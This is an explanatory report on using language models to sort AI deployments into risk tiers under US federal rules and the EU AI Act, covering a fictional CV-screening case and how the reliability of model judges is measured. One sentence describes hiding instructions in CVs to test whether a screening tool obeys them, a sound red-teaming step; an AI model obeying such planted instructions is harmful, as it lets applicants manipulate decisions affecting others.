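# Using Language Models to Sort AI Deployments by Risk

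## Why AI deployments are sorted by risk, and which steps models now take over

Risk tiering means sorting AI systems into categories that determine how much scrutiny each one gets. Reviewers usually sort deployments, meaning AI systems put to a particular use, by a particular organisation, on particular people. The same language model can draft a newsletter in one office and rank job applicants in another, and only the ranking calls for much scrutiny. Each category, or risk tier, has its own requirements, which range from none, through testing and documentation, to a ban.

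Governments and companies sort AI deployments by risk because they have too few people to examine them all. Sorting also takes work, and organisations have begun to give parts of it to language models. A reviewing model is a language model that classifies, reads about, tests or flags another AI system, called the reviewed system. Its purpose is triage, which means sorting cases quickly so that scarce attention goes to those that most need it.

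### The scale of the problem in the US government

US federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence services, must list their AI uses in a public inventory at least once a year. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked three yearly releases and counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Agencies placed 445 of the 2025 uses in the class that requires extra safeguards, according to the news outlet Government Executive (2026).

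Even 3,611 is an undercount. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, sets the inventory's rules. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies certify common off-the-shelf products in bulk and describe a use of these products individually only if it belongs to the class with extra safeguards. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in the separate file for these products. That file has no questions about the data Copilot handles or who oversees it.

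OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to all agencies, calls that class high-impact. A use is high-impact when the system's output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights or privacy, on access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services, on health and safety, on critical infrastructure, or on strategic assets. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The memorandum also lists fifteen categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, and pre-employment screening for federal jobs. An official who thinks a presumed use falls outside the definition must put that judgement in writing for the agency's chief AI officer.

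The high-impact label creates work for an agency, which must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. If a use does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop it. The compliance deadline was in April 2026, and FedScoop, which reports on federal technology, found that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, with some removing the high-impact label. Some of those removals may have been correct, but their timing is a reason to check them.

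People outside the agencies cannot easily check whether AI uses are classified correctly. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 uses for 2025, more than any other agency, and rated two of them high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* compares that share with 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. NASA reported one high-impact use in 425, which is less surprising given the work it does. FedScoop did not conclude that HHS had misclassified anything, because the public entries contain too little information to tell.

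Two of that department's entries show how much a risk rating can depend on the description of a tool. In 2024 the department reported a tool for triaging "notices of concern", forms about the safety of children whom it had released from its care. The entry described recommendations on which forms to handle first, and the department rated the use "safety-impacting", one of two labels that "high-impact" later replaced. A very similar entry for 2025 describes only extracting data and checking forms for completeness, and the department determined that the use was not high-impact. A person or model reviewing only the entry cannot tell whether officials removed the prioritising function or just stopped mentioning it.

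Ratings are also inconsistent, both between agencies and within them. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues found that the Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact while the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Veterans Affairs listed two products from the Vivid line with the same reported output but labeled only one high-impact. The researchers could match 272 uses that agencies had rated rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 to entries in the 2025 inventory. By 2025, 228 of these were rated high-impact, 16 were "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and 28 had left the class, although the definitions had barely changed. Agencies did not have to give a written reason for moving a use straight out of the class, and for 18 of the 28 they gave none.

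When the rules required a reason, agencies often gave boilerplate. All 32 Justice Department entries in the presumed-but-not group use the same sentence, which simply says that the use does not meet the definition, and the 109 justifications across government contain only 69 distinct texts. Das and colleagues worked from public entries, so they could not see any analysis behind them, and their matching may have missed uses whose names changed substantially. Some of the 44 downgrades may also reflect real changes in how agencies use the tools. Still, it is hard to explain why two offices rated the same recidivism score differently except by inconsistent judgement. A reviewing model could help because it can apply one reading of the rule to every entry, but it would be difficult to test because the human labels are an unreliable answer key.

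### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU AI Act assigns AI systems to risk tiers by their intended purpose, and it applies to both private companies and public bodies. Article 5 bans some practices outright. For example, employers may not use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026, the article has also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

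The high-risk category sits below the bans and covers permitted uses that carry heavy duties. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into it. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The system's purpose must match a listed use, not just fall within one of these areas.

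Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance, health or reliability. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents its reasoning before the system goes on the market and registers the system. Authorities can request the documentation afterwards.

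So the party that makes the first classification is also the one that saves the most if the risk is rated low. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", where providers adjust a system's measurable features, or the method of measuring risk, until the system falls into a lower tier. The American critics whom FedScoop interviewed suspect agencies of doing something similar when they rely on the words "a principal basis".

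Gasiola and colleagues count three risk levels in the Act: unacceptable, high and minimal. Many summaries add a "limited risk" tier between high and minimal, but it is not a legal category. The term usually refers to the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine and marking synthetic content. Those duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so a reviewer has to check for them separately. Any system that meets none of these tests is minimal-risk, and the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for it.

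Duties for the stand-alone uses in Annex III were due on 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the duties only when its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But the duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generators (Cobalt, 2026).

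For the borderline cases, reviewers can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which contain worked examples for each area. The guidelines will not be binding, even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026.

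### One case, from intake form to decision

Suppose Harrow Freight, a fictional haulage company in Antwerp, wants to buy a tool that screens CVs. Like many employers, it has an internal review for new AI, which in its case has six steps.

The process starts with an intake form, where the recruitment manager writes that the tool "organises applications and helps recruiters find relevant candidates" and that recruiters make every decision. A reviewing model could compare the form with the vendor's product page and notice that the description omits the most important fact, whether the tool scores or ranks people. It could then send that question back to the manager before anyone else spends time on the file.

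The manager replies that the tool marks each applicant as a strong, possible or weak fit and sorts the list by that rating. Someone then has to assign the tool a risk tier. The vendor says its product is exempt because it only does preparatory work, but the European Commission's draft suggests otherwise. A tool that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories can count as preparatory, but one that produces suitability scores falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, on recruitment. Ranking is also not a narrow procedural task, because it is a value judgement. Estimating from a CV how well someone would do a job is likely to be profiling, which would rule out every exemption. Leaving the final decision to recruiters does not make the tool exempt, because human involvement does not change what the tool is for. Selling the CV reader and the scorer as separate modules would not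 make it exempt either, because the Commission assesses such split designs as a whole.

At this step a reviewing model could propose "high-risk", cite the provision, quote the line of the form that the answer is based on, and name the fact that would change the answer. A model can get the tier wrong, as people do. If Harrow were a US federal agency, the tool would be presumed high-impact. Homeland Security reports such a system, an AI-assisted résumé screener. Das and colleagues found that, when asked about the screener's potential impacts, the department answered that a later assessment would identify them.

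Next, the vendor sends a model card, a short public document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and technical documentation, a detailed file on how the provider built and tested the system, written to show compliance. A reviewing model could extract the groups on which the vendor tested the tool, list what is missing, and look for mismatches with the intake form. For example, the vendor may have tested only CVs in English, while Harrow's drivers apply in Dutch, French and Polish. The model depends here on what the vendor chose to write, which may be incomplete. In the 2024 federal inventory, agencies reported complete documentation for 17.2% of entries and none for 16.3%.

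Testing reduces that dependence. A reviewing model could write several hundred pairs of CVs that differ in one respect, such as a foreign surname, a year of parental leave or an earlier graduation date, submit them to the tool and compare the scores. It could also hide instructions in a CV to see whether the tool follows them. Neither test requires the vendor's code, and the OMB memorandum expressly allows agencies without access to the code, model or data to test by querying the service and observing its outputs.

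The next step is to decide from the findings whether to flag the file. The reviewing model might give the file a risk score, and Harrow would pass every file above a certain threshold to a person. Passing a case from the reviewing model to a human or a stronger model is called escalation. People choose the threshold, which determines how many risky deployments go through without further review.

Finally, a compliance officer approves the tool, refuses it, or attaches a condition, such as requiring recruiters to also read a sample of the "weak" applications. A model can draft the officer's memo. In a US agency, the rules reserve two more tasks for people at this step. An independent reviewer who took no part in development examines the impact assessment of a high-impact use, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

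A mistake in one of the six steps can prevent later steps from catching it. If the intake form obscures the ranking and the tool lands in the minimal tier, Harrow never asks for the technical documentation or runs the paired CVs, the two steps most likely to expose the mistake. The same can happen in the federal inventory, because an entry's classification determines which questions the agency must answer. Das and colleagues describe a Justice Department entry for LexisNexis Accurint that moved from rights-impacting in 2024 to presumed-but-not in 2025, although its outputs were described identically in both years. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and the question no longer applied in 2025.

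### Counting what a reviewing model catches

Four numbers measure how well a reviewing model sorts deployments. The example here is an invented batch of 1,000 proposed deployments, 120 of which are truly risky. That share is close to the federal one, since agencies rated about 12% of their uses high-impact.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly risky | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Harmless | 88 | 792 | 880 |
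| Total | 184 | 816 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly risky cases that the model flags, here 96 of 120, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky, here 96 of 184, or 52%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the model flags, here 88 of 880, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly risky, here 12%.

Overall accuracy, which vendors like to quote, is nearly useless for this job. The model in the table sorts 88.8% of cases correctly, but a model that never flags anything would sort 88% correctly and catch no risky deployments. The share of risky files among those left unflagged can also mislead. Only 24 of the 816 unflagged files are risky, about 3%, but those 24 are a fifth of all the risky deployments the review is meant to find.

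Precision depends on the base rate, even when the model stays the same. If only 10 deployments in 1,000 are risky, and recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10%, the model flags 8 risky cases and 99 harmless ones. Precision drops from 52% to about 7%, so reviewers would open about thirteen files for each risky one they found. In a department with two high-impact uses among nearly 450, precision would be about this low or lower, if the department's labels were right.

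All four numbers depend on knowing which cases are truly risky, and for deployments the only record is usually an earlier human judgement. If a model flags PATTERN as risky, for example, it is correct according to the Office of Justice Programs' label but raises a false alarm according to the Bureau of Prisons' label.

### Advising a reviewer, or closing cases alone

How much the 24 missed cases matter depends on what happens to files the model doesn't flag. If the model only advises, a person still opens all 1,000 files, each with the model's proposed tier and notes inside. That person may catch some of the 24, but may also lean on the model's verdict after seeing it first. If the model closes cases alone, nobody opens the 816 unflagged files, so the recall of the whole process can't exceed the model's, however skilled the human reviewers are.

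Organisations can save reviewers' time by letting models close cases. If each file takes half an hour to read, reading all 1,000 takes 500 hours, while reading only the 184 that a model flags takes 92. If the model only advises, reviewers still read every file, so it saves time only to the extent that its notes make each one quicker to read.

Many arrangements fall in between, and in some of them the model ends up closing cases even though nobody decided that it should. Suppose the model only sorts a queue of 1,000 files, with the most worrying first, and the reviewers have time to read 300. The other 700 go through unread, so in practice the model has closed most of the cases it was meant to advise on. The European Commission likewise counts a recruitment tool as influential when it ranks applicants, even though recruiters may override it. Das and colleagues make the same observation about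 triage tools across the federal inventory, where a person formally makes each final decision but the tool has already determined which cases get a quick answer and which get scrutiny. OMB also lists among the risks of AI the case in which an application "silently declines to take an action", as a model does when it fails to flag a file.

Wrongly closed files are also harder to detect than needless flags. A reviewer spends half an hour on a needless flag and knows by the end that it was needless, but a wrongly closed file goes unnoticed until the deployment harms someone who complains. An organisation that lets a model close cases can learn the model's miss rate only by having people read some of the closed files. They have to read many, because a random hundred of the 816 closed files in the batch above would contain only about three risky deployments.

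## How the reliability of a model judge is measured

A model judge is a language model that scores or labels something a human expert would otherwise assess. Researchers check its reliability by having people label a sample of the same items and comparing the two sets of labels, as when reviewers read a sample of the files a model has closed. Classifying an intake form, grading technical documentation and deciding whether a chatbot's reply was harmful are all judging tasks, so errors in judging affect every step of triage.

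### What goes into a judgement

A judge's prompt first states the task, such as deciding whether a proposed use is high-risk. It then gives a rubric describing what counts as meeting each criterion, followed by the material to be judged. The model returns a label or score in a fixed format, often with a short explanation. To validate the judge, developers give the same material and rubric to people who can't see the model's answers, then compare their labels with the model's.

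The method dates from 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for chatbots. Experts and language models both compared pairs of answers, picking the better one or declaring a tie. The models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated the comparison with 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and found agreement of 79% to 85%.

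A model that judges chatbot answers well may not do as well on other material. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Most of the evidence on model judges comes from tasks like these, or from summaries, essays and medical advice. Tests on regulatory material are rarer, though AIReg-Bench covers technical documentation.

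### Why 95% agreement can mean little

Suppose experts label 1,000 proposed deployments and find 40 of them risky. A model judge labels the same files.

| | Judge: risky | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: risky | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Experts: harmless | 15 | 945 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 950 files (95%) but misses 35 of the 40 risky deployments. Raw agreement has the same flaw as overall accuracy, because it mostly reflects the harmless files.

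Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the experts and the judge would match if each assigned labels at random at its usual rate. Here the experts label 4% of files risky and the judge labels 2%, so by chance both would label 0.08% of files risky (4% × 2%) and 94.08% harmless (96% × 98%). Expected agreement is therefore 94.16%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.9416) / (1 − 0.9416), or 0.14. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

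With evenly balanced labels, 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. In *CheckerBench* (2026), people gave a positive label in 332 of 600 comparisons, and the judge matched their labels 92.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.85.

Skewed labels have inflated agreement in real validations too. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checked whether 105 responses were described faithfully and agreed with the researchers on 102 of them. It had labelled all 105 descriptions faithful and missed the three inaccurate ones, so its kappa was zero. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked a set of sentence pairs, 5.5% of which were faulty. The models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found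 47%.

Kappa drops as risky cases become rarer, even if the judge works exactly as before. The reviewing model in the earlier batch of 1,000, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, has a kappa of 0.57 when 120 files are risky, but 0.34 when only 40 are. A low kappa can therefore come from a poor judge or from a shortage of risky cases. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), human annotators agreed on 97.6% of one group of items, but their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.32 because nearly every label was the same. The researchers had based their pass mark on raw agreement because a kappa threshold would have excluded their cleanest data.

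*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing a judge, and proposes averaging the judge's success rates on risky and harmless cases. By that measure the judge in the table scores 55%, while the model with 80% recall scores 85% at either base rate. The argument assumes that the true labels are known, and for AI deployments they often aren't. Still, the average ranks the model with 80% recall higher, as kappa does when both models judge the same files. Raw agreement ranks the other model higher, even though it misses almost every risky case. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both raw agreement and chance-corrected figures because safety labels are so often skewed. For triage, the most useful thing a developer can publish is the full table of counts, because readers can calculate any of these measures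 from it.

Readers should also check whether two published figures count the same cases. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found kappas 34 to 41 points below raw agreement and attributed the gap to chance. Their kappas were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5, but if three labels were equally common, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their raw agreement figure excludes pairs that experts called a tie.

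### Ordered tiers and several raters

Plain kappa treats all mistakes alike, but calling a banned system minimal-risk is worse than calling it high-risk. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two labels, so a two-tier mistake counts four times as much as a one-tier mistake. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

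Suppose experts place 100 systems in three tiers, with 60 minimal-risk, 30 high-risk and 10 banned. One model gets everything right except that it calls five banned systems high-risk. A second model differs only in calling those five minimal-risk. Plain kappa is nearly the same for both, at 0.91 and 0.90, while weighted kappa is 0.94 for the first and 0.75 for the second. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) uses weighted kappa to compare a model's scores for medical case reports with those of clinicians. The measure's drawback for triage is that its weights are symmetrical, so it penalizes rating a system one tier too low as much as rating it one tier too high.

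Cohen's kappa also needs exactly two raters who label the same files, but a compliance team may have five people who each read only some of the files. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters, missing labels and ordered categories. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement comes from comparing labels that different people gave the same file, and expected disagreement comes from comparing labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Like kappa, alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

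### Disagreement among experts

When experts disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose two experts disagree on 20% of yes-or-no cases. The judge must contradict one of them each time, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. A score of 88% would then be close to the maximum, but it would be poor if the experts always agreed.

Medicine has the best data on this. HealthBench is a dataset in which physicians decide whether chatbots' answers meet set criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and the wording of the criteria accounted for 15.8%. Nearly all the rest came from the particular case, so replacing a few unusually harsh or generous raters would hardly have reduced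 the disagreement.

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, though it explained only about 3% of the total variation. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The same may be true of risk tiers, where a vague intake form could cause disagreement among reviewers who would agree if they knew what the tool did. Nobody has run a comparable analysis on the federal inventory.

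A model judge's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which tests models on Brazilian university entrance exams, two people grading the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.82. The model judge's kappa was 0.69 with one of them and 0.64 with the other, so it was usable but clearly worse than a second human grader.

### When a model may replace a human rater

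A developer with these figures still has to decide whether the model is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for making that decision. The test needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three compliance officers and a model each label the same 100 intake forms. The test works as follows:

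1. Set one officer aside. For each form, count how many of the other two officers the model matches, and how many the absent officer matches.
2. Give the model a point if it matches at least as many as the absent officer does, and give the officer a point on the same terms. A tie earns both a point.
3. Work out the share of forms on which each earned a point, and subtract a margin from the officer's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
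4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the officer's reduced share.
5. Repeat with each officer set aside in turn, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the officers.

The expert margin makes the test easier to pass than it sounds. Given enough forms, a model that earns points on 70% of them can still win against an officer who earns points on 85%. Calderon and colleagues let users set the margin according to how serious mistakes would be, and missing a high-risk deployment would justify a smaller margin.

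The basic test also fails when labels are skewed. In one part of SummEval, a dataset of rated news summaries, the majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of items. Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge answering "5" every time would pass. A reviewing model that called every deployment harmless could also pass. They suggest weighting labels in proportion to their rarity. Even then, a random sample of 100 files would usually contain too few risky ones for a useful test, so a developer would have to add known risky cases.

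The original experiments applied the test to six models from 2024 on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval when the prompt contained no examples.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for teams whose members label different files. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin, which by default allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a judge that always gives the most common label should do badly.

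The study tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the hate speech dataset. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. There, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

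Passing the test means little if the human raters barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. No test based on human labels can detect a bias that the raters and the model share.

### Position, length and leniency

Even a judge with good overall agreement can make errors that lean in one direction. The 2023 MT-Bench paper described three such biases. Judges favoured answers because of their position, because they were long, or because the judge had written them.

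Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pair of answers in both orders to measure position bias. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points off, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was 19 points off.

Whether a model judge favours the first or second answer it sees can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared news summaries and mostly favoured the one shown second. A developer can't correct this bias with a fixed adjustment from another study. A better remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and send the case to a person if the verdict changes. The bias matters more when a model ranks a queue by comparing files in pairs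 than when it labels each file separately.

Length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it did. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they used a single rubric and short chatbot answers, so their finding doesn't rule out that a vendor's 200-page file has an advantage over a 20-page one.

Leniency is the most dangerous of these biases for triage. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge's main error was accepting answers that human graders had failed. The paper calls this the preferable kind of error for a benchmark that ranks models, since a judge that is equally lenient to every model doesn't change their ranking. In a compliance review, the same leniency would let missing tests and undocumented risks through.

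Some models are also stricter judges than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 judges on school essays and found that each had its own consistent tendency to score harshly or generously. Averaging repeated scores didn't help, because the average converged on the same wrong score. In *EJAI* (2026), a benchmark on the environmental effects of data centers, GPT-6 Astra was a stricter judge than GPT-4o. When an organisation upgrades its reviewing model, the number of flagged files may therefore change even if the deployments haven't, and the organisation would need to validate the new judge from scratch.

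### Variation between runs

The same model can also give the same file different scores each time it judges it. Much of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's output. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored each of 30 items five times. The typical spread of the scores (their standard deviation) was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The ranking of the items was about equally accurate at all three temperatures, so the variation matters less for sorting a queue than for deciding whether a file passes a fixed cut-off.

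Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make a judge fully repeatable. When Norman and colleagues did this, agreement between runs averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench, on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts.

A judge can be consistent across runs and still judge badly. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between runs in that study, at 0.99, but also the worst position bias. Repeated runs can identify files on which a judge's answers vary, but not mistakes it makes every time.

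### Rubrics that improve agreement

Developers can improve a judge by changing its rubric, and grading each criterion yes or no is among the better-supported changes. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had models grade research reports against 2,593 criteria. The judges' agreement with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three possible grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with only yes or no. Part of that gain comes from having fewer grades to choose from, because a judge guessing at random would score about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three.

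Asking the model about each criterion separately also helps. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o checked whether answers followed a list of instructions. When it received all the yes-or-no questions at once, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.17 with human scores, and it answered "yes" far too often. Asking one question per call raised the correlation to 0.46, and Llama 3.1 70B improved by almost the same amount. Both are 2024 models, so newer ones may handle long lists better. In the same study, context and scored sample essays helped GPT-4o grade essays, but examples didn't reliably help with the instruction lists.

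Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always work better than asking for one overall score. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's single overall rating correlated better with human ratings, at 0.54, than its separate answers did. Huynh and colleagues suspect the cause was how they combined the answers. They used the share of "yes" responses, which gave trivial and essential instructions equal weight. Risk tiers have an advantage because the law often states how to combine the answers. For example, profiling rules out the Annex III exemption whatever the other answers are.

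Scoring each criterion separately also shows where a judge is weak. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa with the human consensus was between 0.56 and 0.75, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A developer who saw only the overall figure wouldn't know on which criteria a person should check the model's answers.

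Rewriting a rubric until several models agree requires no human labels, but it may not bring the models closer to human judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this method with five judges from three companies, using an editing model to rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, alpha among the judges rose by 0.07, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On two other datasets, neither measure clearly improved. An organisation that tunes its rubric this way could end up with several models that agree on the wrong tier, and it would need labels from its own experts to find the error.

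## Assigning a proposed use to a risk tier

To assign a risk tier, a reviewing model turns a short description of a proposed use into fields, finds the relevant legal text, applies the rules in order, and returns a legal category with reasons. Researchers have tested models on this task directly, but the main tests all use the EU AI Act, and a language model invented most of the uses in them. These tests provide little evidence of how well a model would apply the US standard of whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision.

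### Turning a description into fields

A tier usually depends on a few facts, which free text can bury or omit, so most published systems first sort the description into fields. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) uses five, shown here with examples for an attendance tool: the domain (education), the purpose (tracking attendance), the capability that serves it (matching students' faces to a database), the organisation that runs the system (a school), and the people it affects (students). *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) records the organisation's role under the Act, the intended use, the type of system, the input data and the domain.

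The first list has no field for the data or the organisation's legal role, and the second has none for the people affected. The European Commission's draft guidelines show why these details matter. A tool that scores creditworthiness falls under Annex III if it assesses individuals, but not if it only assesses companies. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo performs verification, which the Act does not treat as high-risk. If the gate also searches for the face in a criminal database, it becomes remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. Both gates would fit the description "border control, face matching, travellers".

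Broad labels cause the same problem. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, separate a "use case", such as hiring, from a "use", such as analysing videos of job interviews, and from the context, such as who sees the analysis. They argue that the use should determine which risks a reviewer considers. They also point out that knowledge about an AI system is spread across many roles, so one person can rarely fill in every field. A reviewing model therefore needs to be able to write "not stated" and send a question back. If it has to fill every field, it will guess, and the guess will pass to the next step as fact.

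### Finding the provisions and applying them in order

The simplest way to give a model the law is to paste the relevant articles into a single prompt with the description. With retrieval, a program instead splits the Act into passages, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model only the passages closest to the description. This keeps prompts short, and the organisation can update the stored text when the law changes. But the Act's provisions depend on one another. If the program fetches the exemption in Article 6(3) without the clause on profiling, the model can assign the wrong tier even if its reasoning is sound.

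A retrieval system can also look up worked examples. *EU AI Act's High-Risk & Prohibited AI Use Cases*, a project proposal from Trinity College Dublin, proposes turning the examples in the Commission's guidelines into a searchable database and matching free-text descriptions to them. The project has no results yet.

The third design is a fixed decision tree, in which ordinary software applies the rules and a person or model only answers the questions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built one for the final text of the Act, and two legal experts checked it. In simplified form, it asks:

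1. Does the Act cover this system, or does an exclusion apply, such as the one for military use?
2. Does the system meet the Act's definition of AI?
3. Does it do anything that Article 5 bans?
4. Is it a product that needs a third-party conformity assessment under a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one?
5. Does Annex III list its purpose?
6. If so, does it meet a condition in Article 6(3), and does it profile people?
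7. Does it interact with people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or categorise people biometrically?

The order matters because the exemption in question 6 applies only to systems that are high-risk under question 5. A system that is high-risk under question 4 stays high-risk even if its task is narrow and procedural. Question 7 concerns the transparency duties, which the tree can return alongside a high-risk result.

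The last step is to write down the reasons. *ExploreGen* prompts the model for a description of the system, a classification, a quotation from the Act and an explanation. Under the Commission's draft, a provider claiming an exemption should record the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. A reviewing model could use the same headings, which would make it obvious when nobody had considered profiling.

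### A borderline case under Article 6(3)

Suppose Harrow Freight, the fictional haulage company, wants a second recruitment tool. The company writes on the intake form, "The tool compares completed shortlisting decisions with earlier ones and flags any that depart from company policy. A senior recruiter reviews each flag before we contact candidates."

The proposed use isn't banned, and the tool isn't part of a regulated product. But because it concerns the selection of job applicants, a cautious reviewer would treat it as covered by point 4(a) of Annex III and then check the exemptions. The relevant exemption covers systems that detect deviations from earlier decisions.

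The European Commission's draft sets three conditions for this exemption. The human assessment must be complete before the tool runs. The tool may compare that assessment with past ones, but may not work out its own criteria and propose a new assessment. Finally, a person must properly review the case before anything changes, so the tool must explain any discrepancy it flags. If Harrow's tool gives such explanations, it meets all three conditions and would not be high-risk, so neither the vendor nor Harrow would have the duties that come with that category.

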